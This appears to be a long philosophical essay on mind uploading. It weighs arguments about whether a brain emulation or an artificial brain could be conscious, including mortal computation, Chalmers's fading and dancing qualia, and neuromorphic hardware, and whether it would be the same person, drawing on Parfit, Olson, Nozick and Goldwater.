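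It also may not matter who makes the parts. Imagine two identical machines, each running an emulation of the same brain. One builds its own replacement parts and the other relies on technicians. During a minute in which nothing breaks, the same things happen in both, so it would be strange if only one of them felt pain. Defenders of autopoiesis can answer that a living cell never goes a minute without upkeep. It has to keep pumping ions and replacing molecules, and in a neuron the same activity makes firing possible. This is a real difference between neurons and chips, but it shifts the argument from whether a system makes itself to whether its signalling and upkeep are one process.

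### Wang's dilemma

In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, bases an argument against uploading on this connection between a process and its material. Wang uses the idea of mortal computation, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it can move to a new computer when the old one breaks, whereas a mortal computation depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and ends when that hardware does. For example, if engineers trained a network on a chip whose components all respond slightly differently, the network's settings would suit those components and be of little use on another chip.

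Wang says that mortal computation has three features, and he finds each of them in consciousness:

- It uses up energy and gives off heat to stay in working order. Wang points out that the brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia and coma.
- It is peculiar to one system, shaped by that system's materials and history. In the same way, Wang says, every experience belongs to a particular subject.
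- It wears out. Consciousness, too, fades in sleep, in degenerative disease and finally in death.

He concludes that consciousness is probably a mortal computation, so uploading fails either way. If an upload is an ordinary program, it isn't conscious and doesn't continue anything worth continuing. If it has the three features, it may be conscious, but its consciousness grew out of its own hardware and belongs to it, "no longer to 'me'".

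The dilemma is neat because a believer in uploading has to answer both a doubt about whether the upload has a mind and a version of the identity claim. The parallels behind it are weaker. A processor also uses less energy when idle, which shows that computing takes energy, not that a computation is tied to one chip. People fall asleep and develop dementia because brains tire and deteriorate, which is what we would expect if the mind were a program running on an unreliable machine.

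The second feature matters most. Hinton himself suggested a way around the hardware problem. One mortal computer could teach another to imitate its responses, so that much of what the first had learned would outlast it. This would preserve skills and perhaps memories, though Wang could fairly say that even a good student is a different person from the teacher.

Wang is less convincing when he infers that a conscious upload could not be me because its experiences would belong to it. Tomorrow's experiences will belong to whoever has them, whether or not that person is me. He needs a further premise, that a subject lasts only as long as one particular self-maintaining system. Someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival would reject that premise.

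Wang also considers a reader's question to Gubrud about why people survive the constant replacement of their own molecules. He answers that the brain normally repairs itself, so the system that sustains consciousness carries on, whereas engineers who replace it with something else interrupt that system from outside. This explains why ordinary molecular replacement doesn't kill us. It is less clear why repairs from outside should be fatal, since a surgeon who removes a clot also interferes from outside and the patient normally survives. Wang says the damage adds up and at some point passes a limit, but he doesn't say where the limit is.

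### Meat machines and aliens

The philosopher Ned Block defends a more modest position than the claim that minds need life. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes the computational roles that states play in a mind from the biological mechanisms that fill those roles. Block argues that functionalists, who assume that only the roles matter, have neglected the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary too. A sophisticated AI is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, but the animal is the better candidate if mechanisms do, because its nervous system works much as ours does. Block could be right even if minds do not need life, because his question is about what brains are made of and how they work, not whether a system feeds or repairs itself.

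Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue the other side. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, reports Schwitzgebel's view that consciousness "almost certainly" does not depend on flesh and blood. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and astronomers now avoid assuming that our place in it is special. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) applies this rule to minds. If species elsewhere in the universe behave in ways as sophisticated as ours, we should assume by default that they are conscious too.

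Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a draft from May 2026, extend this into an argument about materials:

1. The universe contains, at some time or other, at least a thousand species that behave in sophisticated ways.
2. These species differ substantially in what they are made of.
3. Some of the species with substantially different materials are conscious.
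4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different materials.

Sophisticated behaviour here means pursuing complex goals, communicating and cooperating, none of which presupposes consciousness. A thousand species capable of it is a cautious estimate. That is one per billion galaxies in the observable universe, whereas the median estimate in a survey of scientists was more than one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime.

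Pober and Schwitzgebel support the second premise with chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that do as well on some of the properties that matter for proteins. Living things might also make heavy use of silicon in the clouds of a planet like Venus, where the main liquid is sulfuric acid. But Pober and Schwitzgebel also cite work concluding that life with a backbone of silicon instead of carbon is almost certainly impossible.

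The third premise applies the Copernican rule. If only species with our chemistry were conscious, we would be remarkably lucky to have it. A critic could answer that luck is not involved, because if only one chemistry produced experience, everyone with experiences would have that chemistry. This is a fair reply, and it means that our being conscious is weak evidence about whether species with other chemistries are. But Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) also rely on symmetry and simplicity. Restricting consciousness to our own chemistry means supposing that swapping a few amino acids would remove all experience from a species that still built cities and told stories about its dead. That claim needs a reason, and nothing about our twenty amino acids provides one.

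This is therefore a good argument against the idea that only Earthly flesh can be conscious. It doesn't refute the claim that minds need life, because all thousand alien species are alive. They eat, grow and reproduce, even in sulfuric acid. Seth could accept the whole argument and still deny that a program has experiences. Universe Today reports that Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about what the argument means for AI.

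Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that robots deserve more caution than aliens. They argue that if designers build a machine to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, those signs are poor evidence that the machine is conscious, since they would be there either way. This mimicry argument clearly applies to a digital twin, but it is harder to apply to an emulation, whose behaviour results from copying the parts of a brain. Pober and Schwitzgebel say their arguments do not cover AI that does not rely on mimicry.

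Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have argued that nothing with a substantially different makeup could work exactly as a human brain does. Pober and Schwitzgebel find this convincing and accept that humanlike consciousness is therefore probably out of reach for such materials, but they insist that other kinds of consciousness are not. That would be enough to defeat the representation claim in some cases, because a machine with an alien sort of mind is still not a statue. People who pay to have their brains scanned, however, hope for their own kind of experience, with their own memories and character, which requires artificial parts that can do what neurons do.

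## Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In the best-known argument that a mind could exist in another material, a hypothetical surgeon replaces a living brain piece by piece until all of it is artificial. Each new piece does the same work as the old one, so the patient behaves normally throughout. Anyone who thinks the finished brain has no mind has to explain when the mind disappeared and why nobody, including the patient, noticed.

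Philosophers were discussing cases like this by 1980. The versions people still argue about come from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and a 1995 paper by Chalmers.

### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes the operation like this:

1. The patient is awake, and only her skull is numb. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain. A cable connects the hand to a computer.
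2. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that models what this layer does. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals almost perfectly match those of the tissue.
3. The patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the scanned neurons and send the program's signals to the rest of her brain instead.
4. When she is satisfied that she can't tell the difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue.
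5. The hand sinks a little deeper and repeats the process until the skull is empty.
6. The surgeon lifts the hand out, the old body dies, and the computer is connected to a new one.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec has the surgeon replace clumps of about 100 neurons at a time instead of layers. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the surgeon would have to repeat the procedure about 860 million times.

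The button can't reassure the patient as intended. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue, her speech, her memory of the previous moment and her opinion about how things look will be the same whether or not she presses it. She would report no difference even if part of her experience had gone. Chalmers built his argument on this fact by asking whether anyone could really lose experience in this way.

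### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, has exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. The qualia in the title are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache.

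Functional organization, which Chalmers also relied on in his answer to Putnam, is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. A description of this pattern is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers mostly uses neurons as the parts, though he would include other cells if they turned out to matter. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organization and are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin may share your organization but not your experiences.

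Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and draws out the consequences:

1. Suppose that a person has a silicon isomorph, called Robot, that experiences nothing.
2. Then there could be a series of brains between the person's and Robot's. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, taking in the same electrical and chemical signals and giving out the same responses. In the next, a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron and is wired directly to the first. This continues until no neurons are left.
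3. All the brains in the series have the same organization, so their owners behave alike and make the same judgements.
4. The person has rich experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
5. Experience is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
6. It is also unlikely to fade, because people in the middle of the series would be wrong about almost everything they were experiencing, although their reasoning was in perfect order.
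7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

If experience vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would turn a whole field of experience off and on. Chalmers argues that even the sharpest changes in nature are continuous when examined closely, which would make this another case of fading. In a later paper, *Mind Uploading* (2014), he adds that engineers could replace the crucial part in ten smaller steps and ask again whether experience fades or vanishes suddenly. Eventually, either experience fades or its presence depends on some tiny component.

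To illustrate fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is halfway along the series. Joe is at a basketball game and talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache, which he feels as a faint twinge. People's experiences also fade when they fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgements change too. Joe is alert and sensible, and he can still tell apart shades of red that look identical to him.

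### A switch between two circuits

The fading argument leaves open whether a silicon brain would have different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. Joe's counterparts in that series would be right about how vivid their experiences were and which shades differed, so they wouldn't be badly mistaken. Chalmers therefore offers another argument, which he considers stronger.

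Suppose a person sees a red apple as red and her silicon isomorph sees it as blue. Her brain could be turned into the isomorph's in ten steps, each replacing a tenth of its neurons with silicon. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must produce a noticeably different experience, even though it changes only a tenth of the brain's parts.

Suppose that engineers build the silicon version of that tenth and install it beside the neurons as a backup, with a switch that sets which circuit affects the rest of the brain. The person looks at the apple while somebody flips the switch back and forth. Her experience "dances" between red and blue, but her brain's functional organization stays the same, so she doesn't react or even think that anything odd is happening. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying full attention could fail to notice such a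 change in her experience.

He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with. The argument also works if silicon produces no experience, since the apple would then look vivid and dim by turns.

Chalmers adds that if people could fail to notice such changes in experience, they might be doing so all the time, because the molecules in everyone's neurons constantly change while the neurons' roles stay the same. He sees no principled reason why silicon should alter experience if ordinary molecular changes don't. Seth could reply that a neuron's metabolism continues while its molecules are replaced, whereas a chip has no metabolism.

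### What the argument would establish

If the argument works, both the representation claim and the life claim are false for a brain of artificial neurons that has the right organization, whether or not those neurons are alive. Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature. He doesn't claim that experience is itself a kind of organization, and he thinks his view is compatible with some forms of dualism. The argument also doesn't show that the patient survives, since a perfect twin would have the same organization but be a different person.

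The argument also assumes that functional isomorphs are possible. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers calls this a substantive claim and notes that no program could be an isomorph if some of what neurons do can't be computed. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if every conscious system had to consist of neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature might not let anything else have the required organization. A defender of the life claim could therefore accept everything Chalmers says about Joe and still deny that anyone could build Robot.

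The argument is harder to apply to an emulation on an ordinary computer. Chalmers extends the series by replacing each neuron with a tiny person. These people gradually take over one another's jobs, leaving written records, until one of them does everything, much like Searle in his room. Chalmers says this system would also have experiences, though the worker would not share them, provided that the marks on paper preserved the brain's causal organization. But functionalists and their critics disagree about whether records updated by a single worker or processor do preserve it. Under IIT, for example, chips wired like neurons could have experiences, but a program running on a conventional processor could not.

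In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec's surgeon sometimes merges the simulations of several clumps of neurons into one more efficient program, a step that the argument clearly doesn't cover. The merged program sends the same signals to the rest of the brain, but it may no longer have parts that correspond to the original neurons. If the surgeon kept merging programs, the result could be something like the table of correct outputs, which even many functionalists don't consider conscious.

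### Searle's patient, and people who deny being blind

Searle described a more disturbing version of the operation in 1992. As doctors replace the patient's brain with silicon, her experience shrinks, and she is amazed to find she no longer controls her behavior. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to shout, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." Instead she hears her own voice say that she sees a red object.

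This patient is right about her experience, so her case avoids the implausibility of Joe's. But Chalmers asks where her amazement could come from. Her remaining neurons do what they would have done without the operation, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips produce the new thoughts. Unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain, nothing in her head could be the thought that she is going blind. This is a good reply, especially to Searle, who believes that brains cause minds.

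Searle could instead say that the patient goes blind without realizing it, and so isn't amazed. Some real patients seem to do this. People with blindness denial insist that they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers answers that illness has damaged these patients' ability to form beliefs, and that they make up explanations for their mistakes, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Chalmers claims only that a rational person with undamaged faculties couldn't be so badly mistaken.

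However, Joe's faculties are undamaged only in the sense that they work as they did before. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that this isn't enough to guarantee that Joe would notice a real change in his experience. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch as before, he says, it is not at all absurd to suppose that introspection would miss the change. A commenter under his post defended Chalmers by pointing out that Chalmers never called such a mistake logically impossible.

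That is true, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, who questions whether the mistake is surprising. Somebody who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks that silicon can produce sincere-sounding reports of experiences that aren't there. If chips replaced the visual parts of Joe's brain, this person would expect them to send the usual signals without the usual experience, and would expect Joe to be fooled. Chalmers relies on people generally being right about their own experience, but we know this only about people whose brains are made of neurons.

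If the sceptic is right that Joe can say "I see bright red" without seeing it, then experience isn't needed to produce those words, and we may wonder whether it produces them in us. Lerchner insists that people say they are in pain because of the pain. He could reply that different causes can have the same effect, as a match and a lighter can both light a candle. This is consistent, but it means that something in the chips has all the effects that pain has in a brain, but doesn't hurt.

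Performing the operation wouldn't settle whether experience changes. Chalmers says he would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But by his own account, he would say the same thing if his experience had changed, so the report isn't evidence either way. His later prediction that people with partly artificial brains would persuade almost everyone by behaving normally is more believable, but it only concerns what others would come to think.

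### Cao on everything a neuron does

The philosopher Rosa Cao objects to an earlier step, the idea that a chip could do everything a neuron does. She argues that neurons do far more than add up signals from other neurons and either fire or stay silent. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to nearby cells without crossing a synapse. Neurons also respond to chemicals in the fluid around them, exchange signals with the brain's other cells, and alter their own structure and sensitivity as they work. A replacement would have to do all of this in the right places at the right times, and Cao doubts that anything non-biological could.

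Chalmers replies to objections of this kind that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, then a silicon brain isn't an isomorph, and the principle doesn't apply to it. This saves the principle, but if silicon does fall short, the principle gives no reason to think that a mind uploaded to silicon would be conscious.

A better reply is that a replacement needs to match only the activities that affect what the rest of the brain does. If nitric oxide matters because it makes neighbouring neurons more likely to fire, an artificial neuron could send its artificial neighbours an electrical signal with the same effect. The match needn't be perfect, because a living neuron doesn't respond exactly the same way each time. Brinz (2026) similarly argues in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that a copy of any natural system has to match the original only within a suitable margin of error. Small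 errors wouldn't undermine the fading argument, because as long as a patient's behaviour and judgements stayed within their normal range, we could still ask how she had failed to notice that her experience was disappearing.

Nobody knows how many of a neuron's activities fall within that margin. Replacement may therefore be possible despite Cao's argument, but anyone who claims that it's possible is making a prediction about biology that they can't yet support.

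### Jaeger on ships and cells

In his essay *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger compares the replacement argument to the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose rotten planks the Athenians replaced one by one until none of the originals remained. He accepts that planks can be replaced, because each has a fixed shape and a definite job, and shipwrights can remove it in dry dock without affecting the others. He argues that cells are different, because what a neuron does depends on its history and its surroundings, and both keep changing.

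Jaeger also argues that nobody could list everything a cell might do, even in principle, because cells produce and maintain themselves, as Maturana and Varela had stressed. Each process in a cell depends on the others, so according to Jaeger the cell constantly remakes the rules of its own behaviour. He concludes that a machine, which runs on rules somebody imposed from outside, could never match all of a cell's possible behaviour.

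Even if he is right about this, the switch argument only requires a chip to match what a neuron does while somebody looks at an apple for ten seconds, not everything the neuron might do in forty years. The unpredictability of cells is a much bigger problem for people who want to live in an artificial brain for centuries. They would need parts that kept learning and changing as neurons do, or they would gradually become less like the people they had been.

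Jaeger says the argument begs the question by assuming that neurons affect one another only through electrical pulses. This is unfair to Chalmers, whose chips also take in and release chemicals, and who is willing to replace other cells or to work with parts smaller than neurons. But Jaeger is right that Chalmers assumes, without proving it, that at some level of detail the brain divides into parts whose effects on one another can be specified.

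Jaeger also objects that a living brain can't be shut down while its parts are replaced. Every swap takes time, he says, and any interruption would be lethal. That may be true of the whole organism, but people lose neurons throughout their lives without dying. In both Moravec's and Chalmers's scenarios, the replacement runs alongside the tissue before taking over, which would make any gap very short.

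Finally, Jaeger says that the mind might disappear at some particular swap, and he challenges believers to run the experiment. It could show whether artificial parts can do the work of neurons, which would be a remarkable discovery, but it could not show whether the mind had disappeared.

### What artificial neurons can do

Engineers have been building artificial neurons for decades. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas made an analogue circuit that responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex, though its voltages are about ten times as large. The circuit reproduces the timing and shape of the spikes by moving electrons, whereas a neuron produces spikes by letting ions through its membrane.

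Engineers often use memristors as artificial synapses. These are electrical components whose conductivity changes with the current that has passed through them, so a well-used connection can become stronger and stay that way, as some synapses do when a person learns. In 2024, researchers reported a related device that uses ions to imitate how a neuron's branches combine signals.

Brinz asks how much of a brain such devices would have to reproduce to duplicate it instead of only simulating it. He explains the difference with a model of a forest fire, in which fire spreads across a grid from burning trees to their neighbours. A laptop running the model simulates the fire. Students could also place candles on a chessboard and light them by hand according to the model's rules. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads only because the students light them. If the students instead arrange matches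 so that each lights the next, they have duplicated the fire, because the board has the properties the model describes and those properties change for the same reasons as in the model.

Whether something is a duplicate therefore depends on the model. An artificial heart duplicates a heart as a pump but not as living tissue, while a heart printed from human cells does the reverse.

For the brain, Brinz uses a model that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. The main equation for each neuron is

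C · dv/dt = k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) − u + I

Here v is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, k is a constant, and I is the current arriving from other neurons. When v is between the resting level v_r and the threshold v_t, the product of the two brackets is negative, so the voltage falls back towards rest. Above the threshold the product is positive, and the voltage shoots up in a spike. The term u, which has its own equation, stands for the combined effect of currents through the membrane's channels and helps bring the voltage down again. Each synapse has four more equations, for its strength, its conductivity, an enzyme and dopamine.

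Brinz derives six requirements from this model and finds existing hardware that seems to meet each of the first five.

| Requirement | Existing hardware |
|---|---|
| Huge numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses | SpiNNaker2, a system designed for up to 10 million hardware neurons |
| Spiking voltages | The 1991 silicon neuron |
| Signals carried by ions | Experimental chips that use differences in ion concentration |
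| Synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes | A device from 2020 that joins an organic circuit to dopamine-releasing cells |
| Short-term and long-term changes in synapses | Memristors |
| Connections like those in a brain | None clearly identified |

No device meets all six requirements, and Brinz says none comes close. SpiNNaker2's entries in the table are also generous, because its units are digital processor cores that calculate what neurons would do. Even a machine that met every requirement might not satisfy Cao, because the equations leave out nitric oxide, metabolism and all cells other than neurons. Brinz expects researchers to find further requirements.

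Brinz suggests that duplicating the brain's computations may be enough for many mental abilities. If the strength of a connection doubles in a simple neural network, the resistance of a memristor representing it can change in proportion. A digital computer stores the same strength as a pattern of 32 charged or empty capacitors, and nothing in the pattern doubles. The capacitors representing two connected neurons are also no more connected to each other than to any others. Brinz therefore thinks a digital emulation doesn't duplicate even the brain's computations, while a small analogue chip might duplicate those of a simple network.

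Brinz offers a machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys as a duplicate of an extremely simple network. Nobody would conclude that the levers feel anything. To know whether a duplicate of a brain would be conscious, we would need to know which model describes what matters for consciousness, and Brinz doesn't claim to have such a model.

Engineers might need living material for practical reasons. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) treats as an open question how closely hardware must resemble the brain to match its adaptability, robustness and low energy use. If these traits depend heavily on living cells, chip designers will have to work with synthetic biologists. The resulting machine could be a mind in a new medium without contradicting the life claim.

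### One neuron or 86 billion

Successfully replacing one neuron would be weak evidence that replacing a whole brain would work. People lose single neurons without noticing, so a patient would feel fine even if the chip did nothing. If surgeons repeated the operation billions of times, faults too small to matter in one chip could add up or make one another worse. SpiNNaker2 also has only about one hardware neuron for every 8,600 in a human brain.

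Replacing the whole brain may be easier in one respect than replacing one neuron. A single chip surrounded by living cells has to take in and release the chemicals they use. Once its neighbours are also chips, they can exchange digital signals, and the chemistry is needed only where the artificial brain meets the rest of the body. Engineers might therefore build a complete artificial brain long before they could install one in stages.

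That would be a problem for the argument, which depends on the stages in between. If partly artificial brains can't work, there is no Joe, and nobody has to explain how he could be so wrong. Chalmers replies that technical obstacles, such as a lack of room in the skull, don't affect the principle. He thinks it would be arbitrary if the principle applied only to systems that happened to allow gradual replacement. This reply is persuasive about a lack of room, but less so if mixed brains fail because neurons need something from their neighbours that no chip can provide, since experience might require that same thing.

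In most proposals for uploading, technicians would scan the brain and build the whole replica at once instead of replacing neurons in stages. The argument from gradual replacement can still apply, because a machine built all at once could have exactly the same organization as one that had replaced a brain piece by piece. A critic who said that only the gradually built machine was conscious would have to hold that its history affected its experience without leaving any trace in its present structure.

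## The teletransporter and the problem of two copies

A replica could have a mind and still not be the person its makers copied. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised this problem in a 1775 letter to Lord Kames. He asked whether, if his brain lost its structure and the same materials became an intelligent being again long afterwards, "that being will be me". He then asked whether two or three such beings made from his brain would all be him. If they were, they would all have to be one and the same being.

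If the replica is conscious and remembers the original's life as if it had lived it, the question remains whether the original has survived or somebody else now has their memories.

### Parfit's trip to Mars

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the problem its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had described a similar machine in 1957. In Parfit's story, he steps into a scanner on Earth that records the exact state of every cell in his body while destroying it. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds a duplicate out of new matter. The man on Mars remembers pressing the scanner's button a moment ago, and he has the cut that Parfit gave himself while shaving that morning. The teletransporter is a fast way to travel if this man is Parfit, but if he is someone else, it has killed Parfit.

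Parfit then imagines a newer scanner that leaves the body intact. He walks out of the booth on Earth and talks to his duplicate on Mars over a video link. The scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. The duplicate promises to look after his family and finish his book. This might console him a little, but few people in his position would expect to go on living on Mars, even though the machine there has done exactly what it did in the first story.

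Chalmers turns this thought into an argument against destructive uploading. In his example, technicians upload a man called Dave without harming his brain. Chalmers calls the biological man BioDave and the upload DigiDave.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

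The first premise fits how we would treat the two of them, since we would expect BioDave to keep Dave's house and friends. The second is plausible because the computer does the same thing whether or not a living brain remains in the next room.

### Why Dave can't be both copies

Reid's question about several beings leads to a stricter argument. Suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain, and technicians load the scan data into two computers at the same moment, producing uploads A and B.

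1. Suppose Dave is A.
2. A and B came from Dave in the same way and resemble him equally, so whatever makes Dave A also makes him B.
3. If Dave is A and Dave is B, then A is B.
4. But A and B are two. Somebody could switch A off while B carried on talking.
5. So Dave is not A and, by the same reasoning, he is not B.

The third step relies only on the logic of numerical identity. Someone who believes in souls could reject the second step by saying that Dave's soul went into A. Nobody could check this, though, because B would be as sure as A of being Dave.

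In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson (2017) extends the argument to a single upload. Exactly the same thing happens to A whether or not anyone makes B. Olson argues that if this process doesn't turn Dave into A when there are two uploads, it could hardly do so when there is one.

This last step is questionable, because living things sometimes divide too. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares uploading with the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens to about 1 in 200 embryos. The twins are different people, so the embryo can't be both of them. But an early embryo can also lose a few cells and develop normally, and then we would say that it survived. So whether the embryo continues as one group of cells seems to depend partly on whether the other group becomes a twin. If that can be true of an embryo, Olson needs a further reason why it can't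 be true of Dave.

### Survival on condition that nobody makes a second copy

The standard defense of uploading begins with psychological continuity. Reid showed why this continuity has to run through a chain of memories. He imagined a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. If direct memory were the test, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Defenders of psychological continuity answer that overlapping memories are enough, so the general is the boy.

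Overlapping chains don't solve the problem of two copies, because one chain leads from Dave to A and another to B. Parfit and the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker therefore added the condition that a later person is you only if nobody else at that time is continuous with you. Under this no-branching condition, Dave survives an upload that makes one copy but not an upload that makes two.

Olson finds the clause arbitrary. The second upload has no effect on the first, so he asks how making it could end Dave's life. The clause also implies that a harmless scan would kill Dave in nondestructive uploading, because the man on the table and the upload would both be continuous with him, and so neither would be him. For all Olson knows, Martians are scanning his brain now and building a copy. If so, he could cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with his memories would finish the sentence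 without noticing anything.

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from 1981, avoids this result. According to Nozick, you are whoever continues you most closely, if the match is close enough and there is no tie. The man on the table has Dave's body as well as his memories, so he is Dave and the upload is somebody new. If the scan destroys the brain, the upload is the closest continuer and Dave lives on in the computer. If there are two equally good uploads, they tie and neither is Dave.

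Nozick illustrated the theory with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose a few members kept meeting in Istanbul and believed the others were dead. They could reasonably say they were the Vienna Circle, until they learned that a larger group had been meeting in America.

This works well for a discussion group, because little depends on who has the right to the name, but it is harder to accept for a person. Imagine that upload A wakes up in London, believing that he is Dave. According to Nozick, he is right if he is the only upload, but wrong if another one started in Tokyo at the same time. He could examine his memories and circuits for years without finding out whether he is Dave. Chalmers notes that many people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something outside the survivor. The case of the twins suggests that survival sometimes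 does depend on such things, though it doesn't make that dependence any easier to care about.

### Why nobody can telegraph a dog

Olson thinks uploading fails mainly because we are material things, and not because of the problem of two copies, since that problem also arises for teletransporters. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once. To move one, you have to move at least some of its matter. So nobody could send a person by telegraph, any more than they could send a stone or a dog.

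The animal a person sees in the mirror seems to be exactly that person's size, shape and weight, and Olson draws the simplest conclusion, that we are those animals. A scan may leave an animal alone, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it doesn't turn the animal into information and put it in a computer. No computer was once an embryo, as every human animal was. The same objection applies if we are brains, because scanning a brain doesn't move it into a computer either.

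Believers in psychological continuity usually answer with the example of a brain transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would expect you to wake up in that body rather than stay behind in the old one. This suggests that a person and an animal are different things, even if they normally occupy the same space. Some philosophers compare them to a statue and its clay, which are different things because one can outlast the other. A person might likewise outlast the animal they now consist of.

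This is a reasonable answer to the claim that we are animals, but it doesn't show that anyone could survive uploading, because a transplanted brain takes its matter with it. Olson makes a similar point about the comparison with clay, arguing that even if a person is distinct from an animal, a person made entirely of matter still has to get into the computer.

Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider raised a related objection in 2012. Ordinary objects move along continuous paths, so a parcel that was in Leeds this morning and is in York now must have passed through the places in between. An uploaded person would be in the skull at one moment and in the computer at the next, without having travelled between them. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) quote Corabi and Schneider's description of this motion as "oddly discontinuous".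 Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location, because a mind is something a brain instantiates, not an object inside it. They add that a function can pass from one thing to another without travelling between them. For instance, when an artificial neuron takes over from a living one, the function moves a few hundredths of a millimetre without crossing the gap.

A function can pass from one thing to another without crossing the space between them. When a football team substitutes its goalkeeper, the job of keeping goal passes from one player to the other without crossing the pitch, but the first goalkeeper doesn't become the second. Wiley and Koene's answer therefore works only if a person is more like the job than the player.

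### Can anyone fax a person?

Olson points out that a person who moved into a computer could not be the computer. The machine existed before the move, and nobody thinks that Dave used to be an idle computer as well as a man. If running the program also made the machine a person, there would be two people with the same memories, and neither could tell which of them was Dave. Anyone who believes in uploading therefore has to say that Dave is something that runs on the machine.

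Many transhumanists say a person is a pattern. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern stays the same while the water changes. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading can work only if something like this is true. As a child, he couldn't understand why the paper was still there after his father had faxed it. He eventually realized that the machine had sent instructions for marking another sheet. According to Goldwater, uploading also sends only information.

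He illustrates the consequences with two artists. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content if a good copy exists, because the novel is an abstract thing that any copy contains, but a painter whose canvas burns has lost the painting, even if a perfect reproduction exists. If people are like paintings, an upload is a reproduction, whereas if they are like novels, they can survive uploading, but there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. Goldwater doesn't decide between these possibilities. He argues only that Chalmers and other defenders of uploading can't consistently treat a person as one particular thing and also send that person as data.

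Comparing people to novels seems to solve the problem of two copies, because A and B would be two instances of one person. It also solves a different puzzle of Olson's. Suppose the British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica of Ludwig Wittgenstein to question about his work, but doesn't want the man himself back, to spare him more suffering over philosophy. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract tourists. Both have a scan of his brain from 1951, and there is nothing they could do differently to get their different results. On the pattern view, the British can't avoid bringing Wittgenstein back, because any replica with the right pattern is Wittgenstein.

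Olson objects that a pattern can't think or change. People who rearrange the chairs in a room from a square into a circle replace the square pattern with another one rather than changing it. But a person does change, for example by falling asleep and waking up, so a person isn't a pattern. Goldwater answers that a novel can change, since an author can revise it, and that a pattern could act through the bodies that contain it.

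However, the two uploads won't stay alike. Suppose A learns Greek and B doesn't. If they are the same person, that person both knows Greek and doesn't. A defender could say that Dave knows Greek in London but not in Tokyo, much as a novel can have a preface in one edition but not in another. This avoids the contradiction but leaves open what Dave should expect if he hears that somebody is about to delete A. Cappuccio (2017) argues similarly in *Mind-upload* that the real problem with uploading is the assumption that minds could still be counted and identified after being reduced to formal patterns, rather than whether machines can be conscious.

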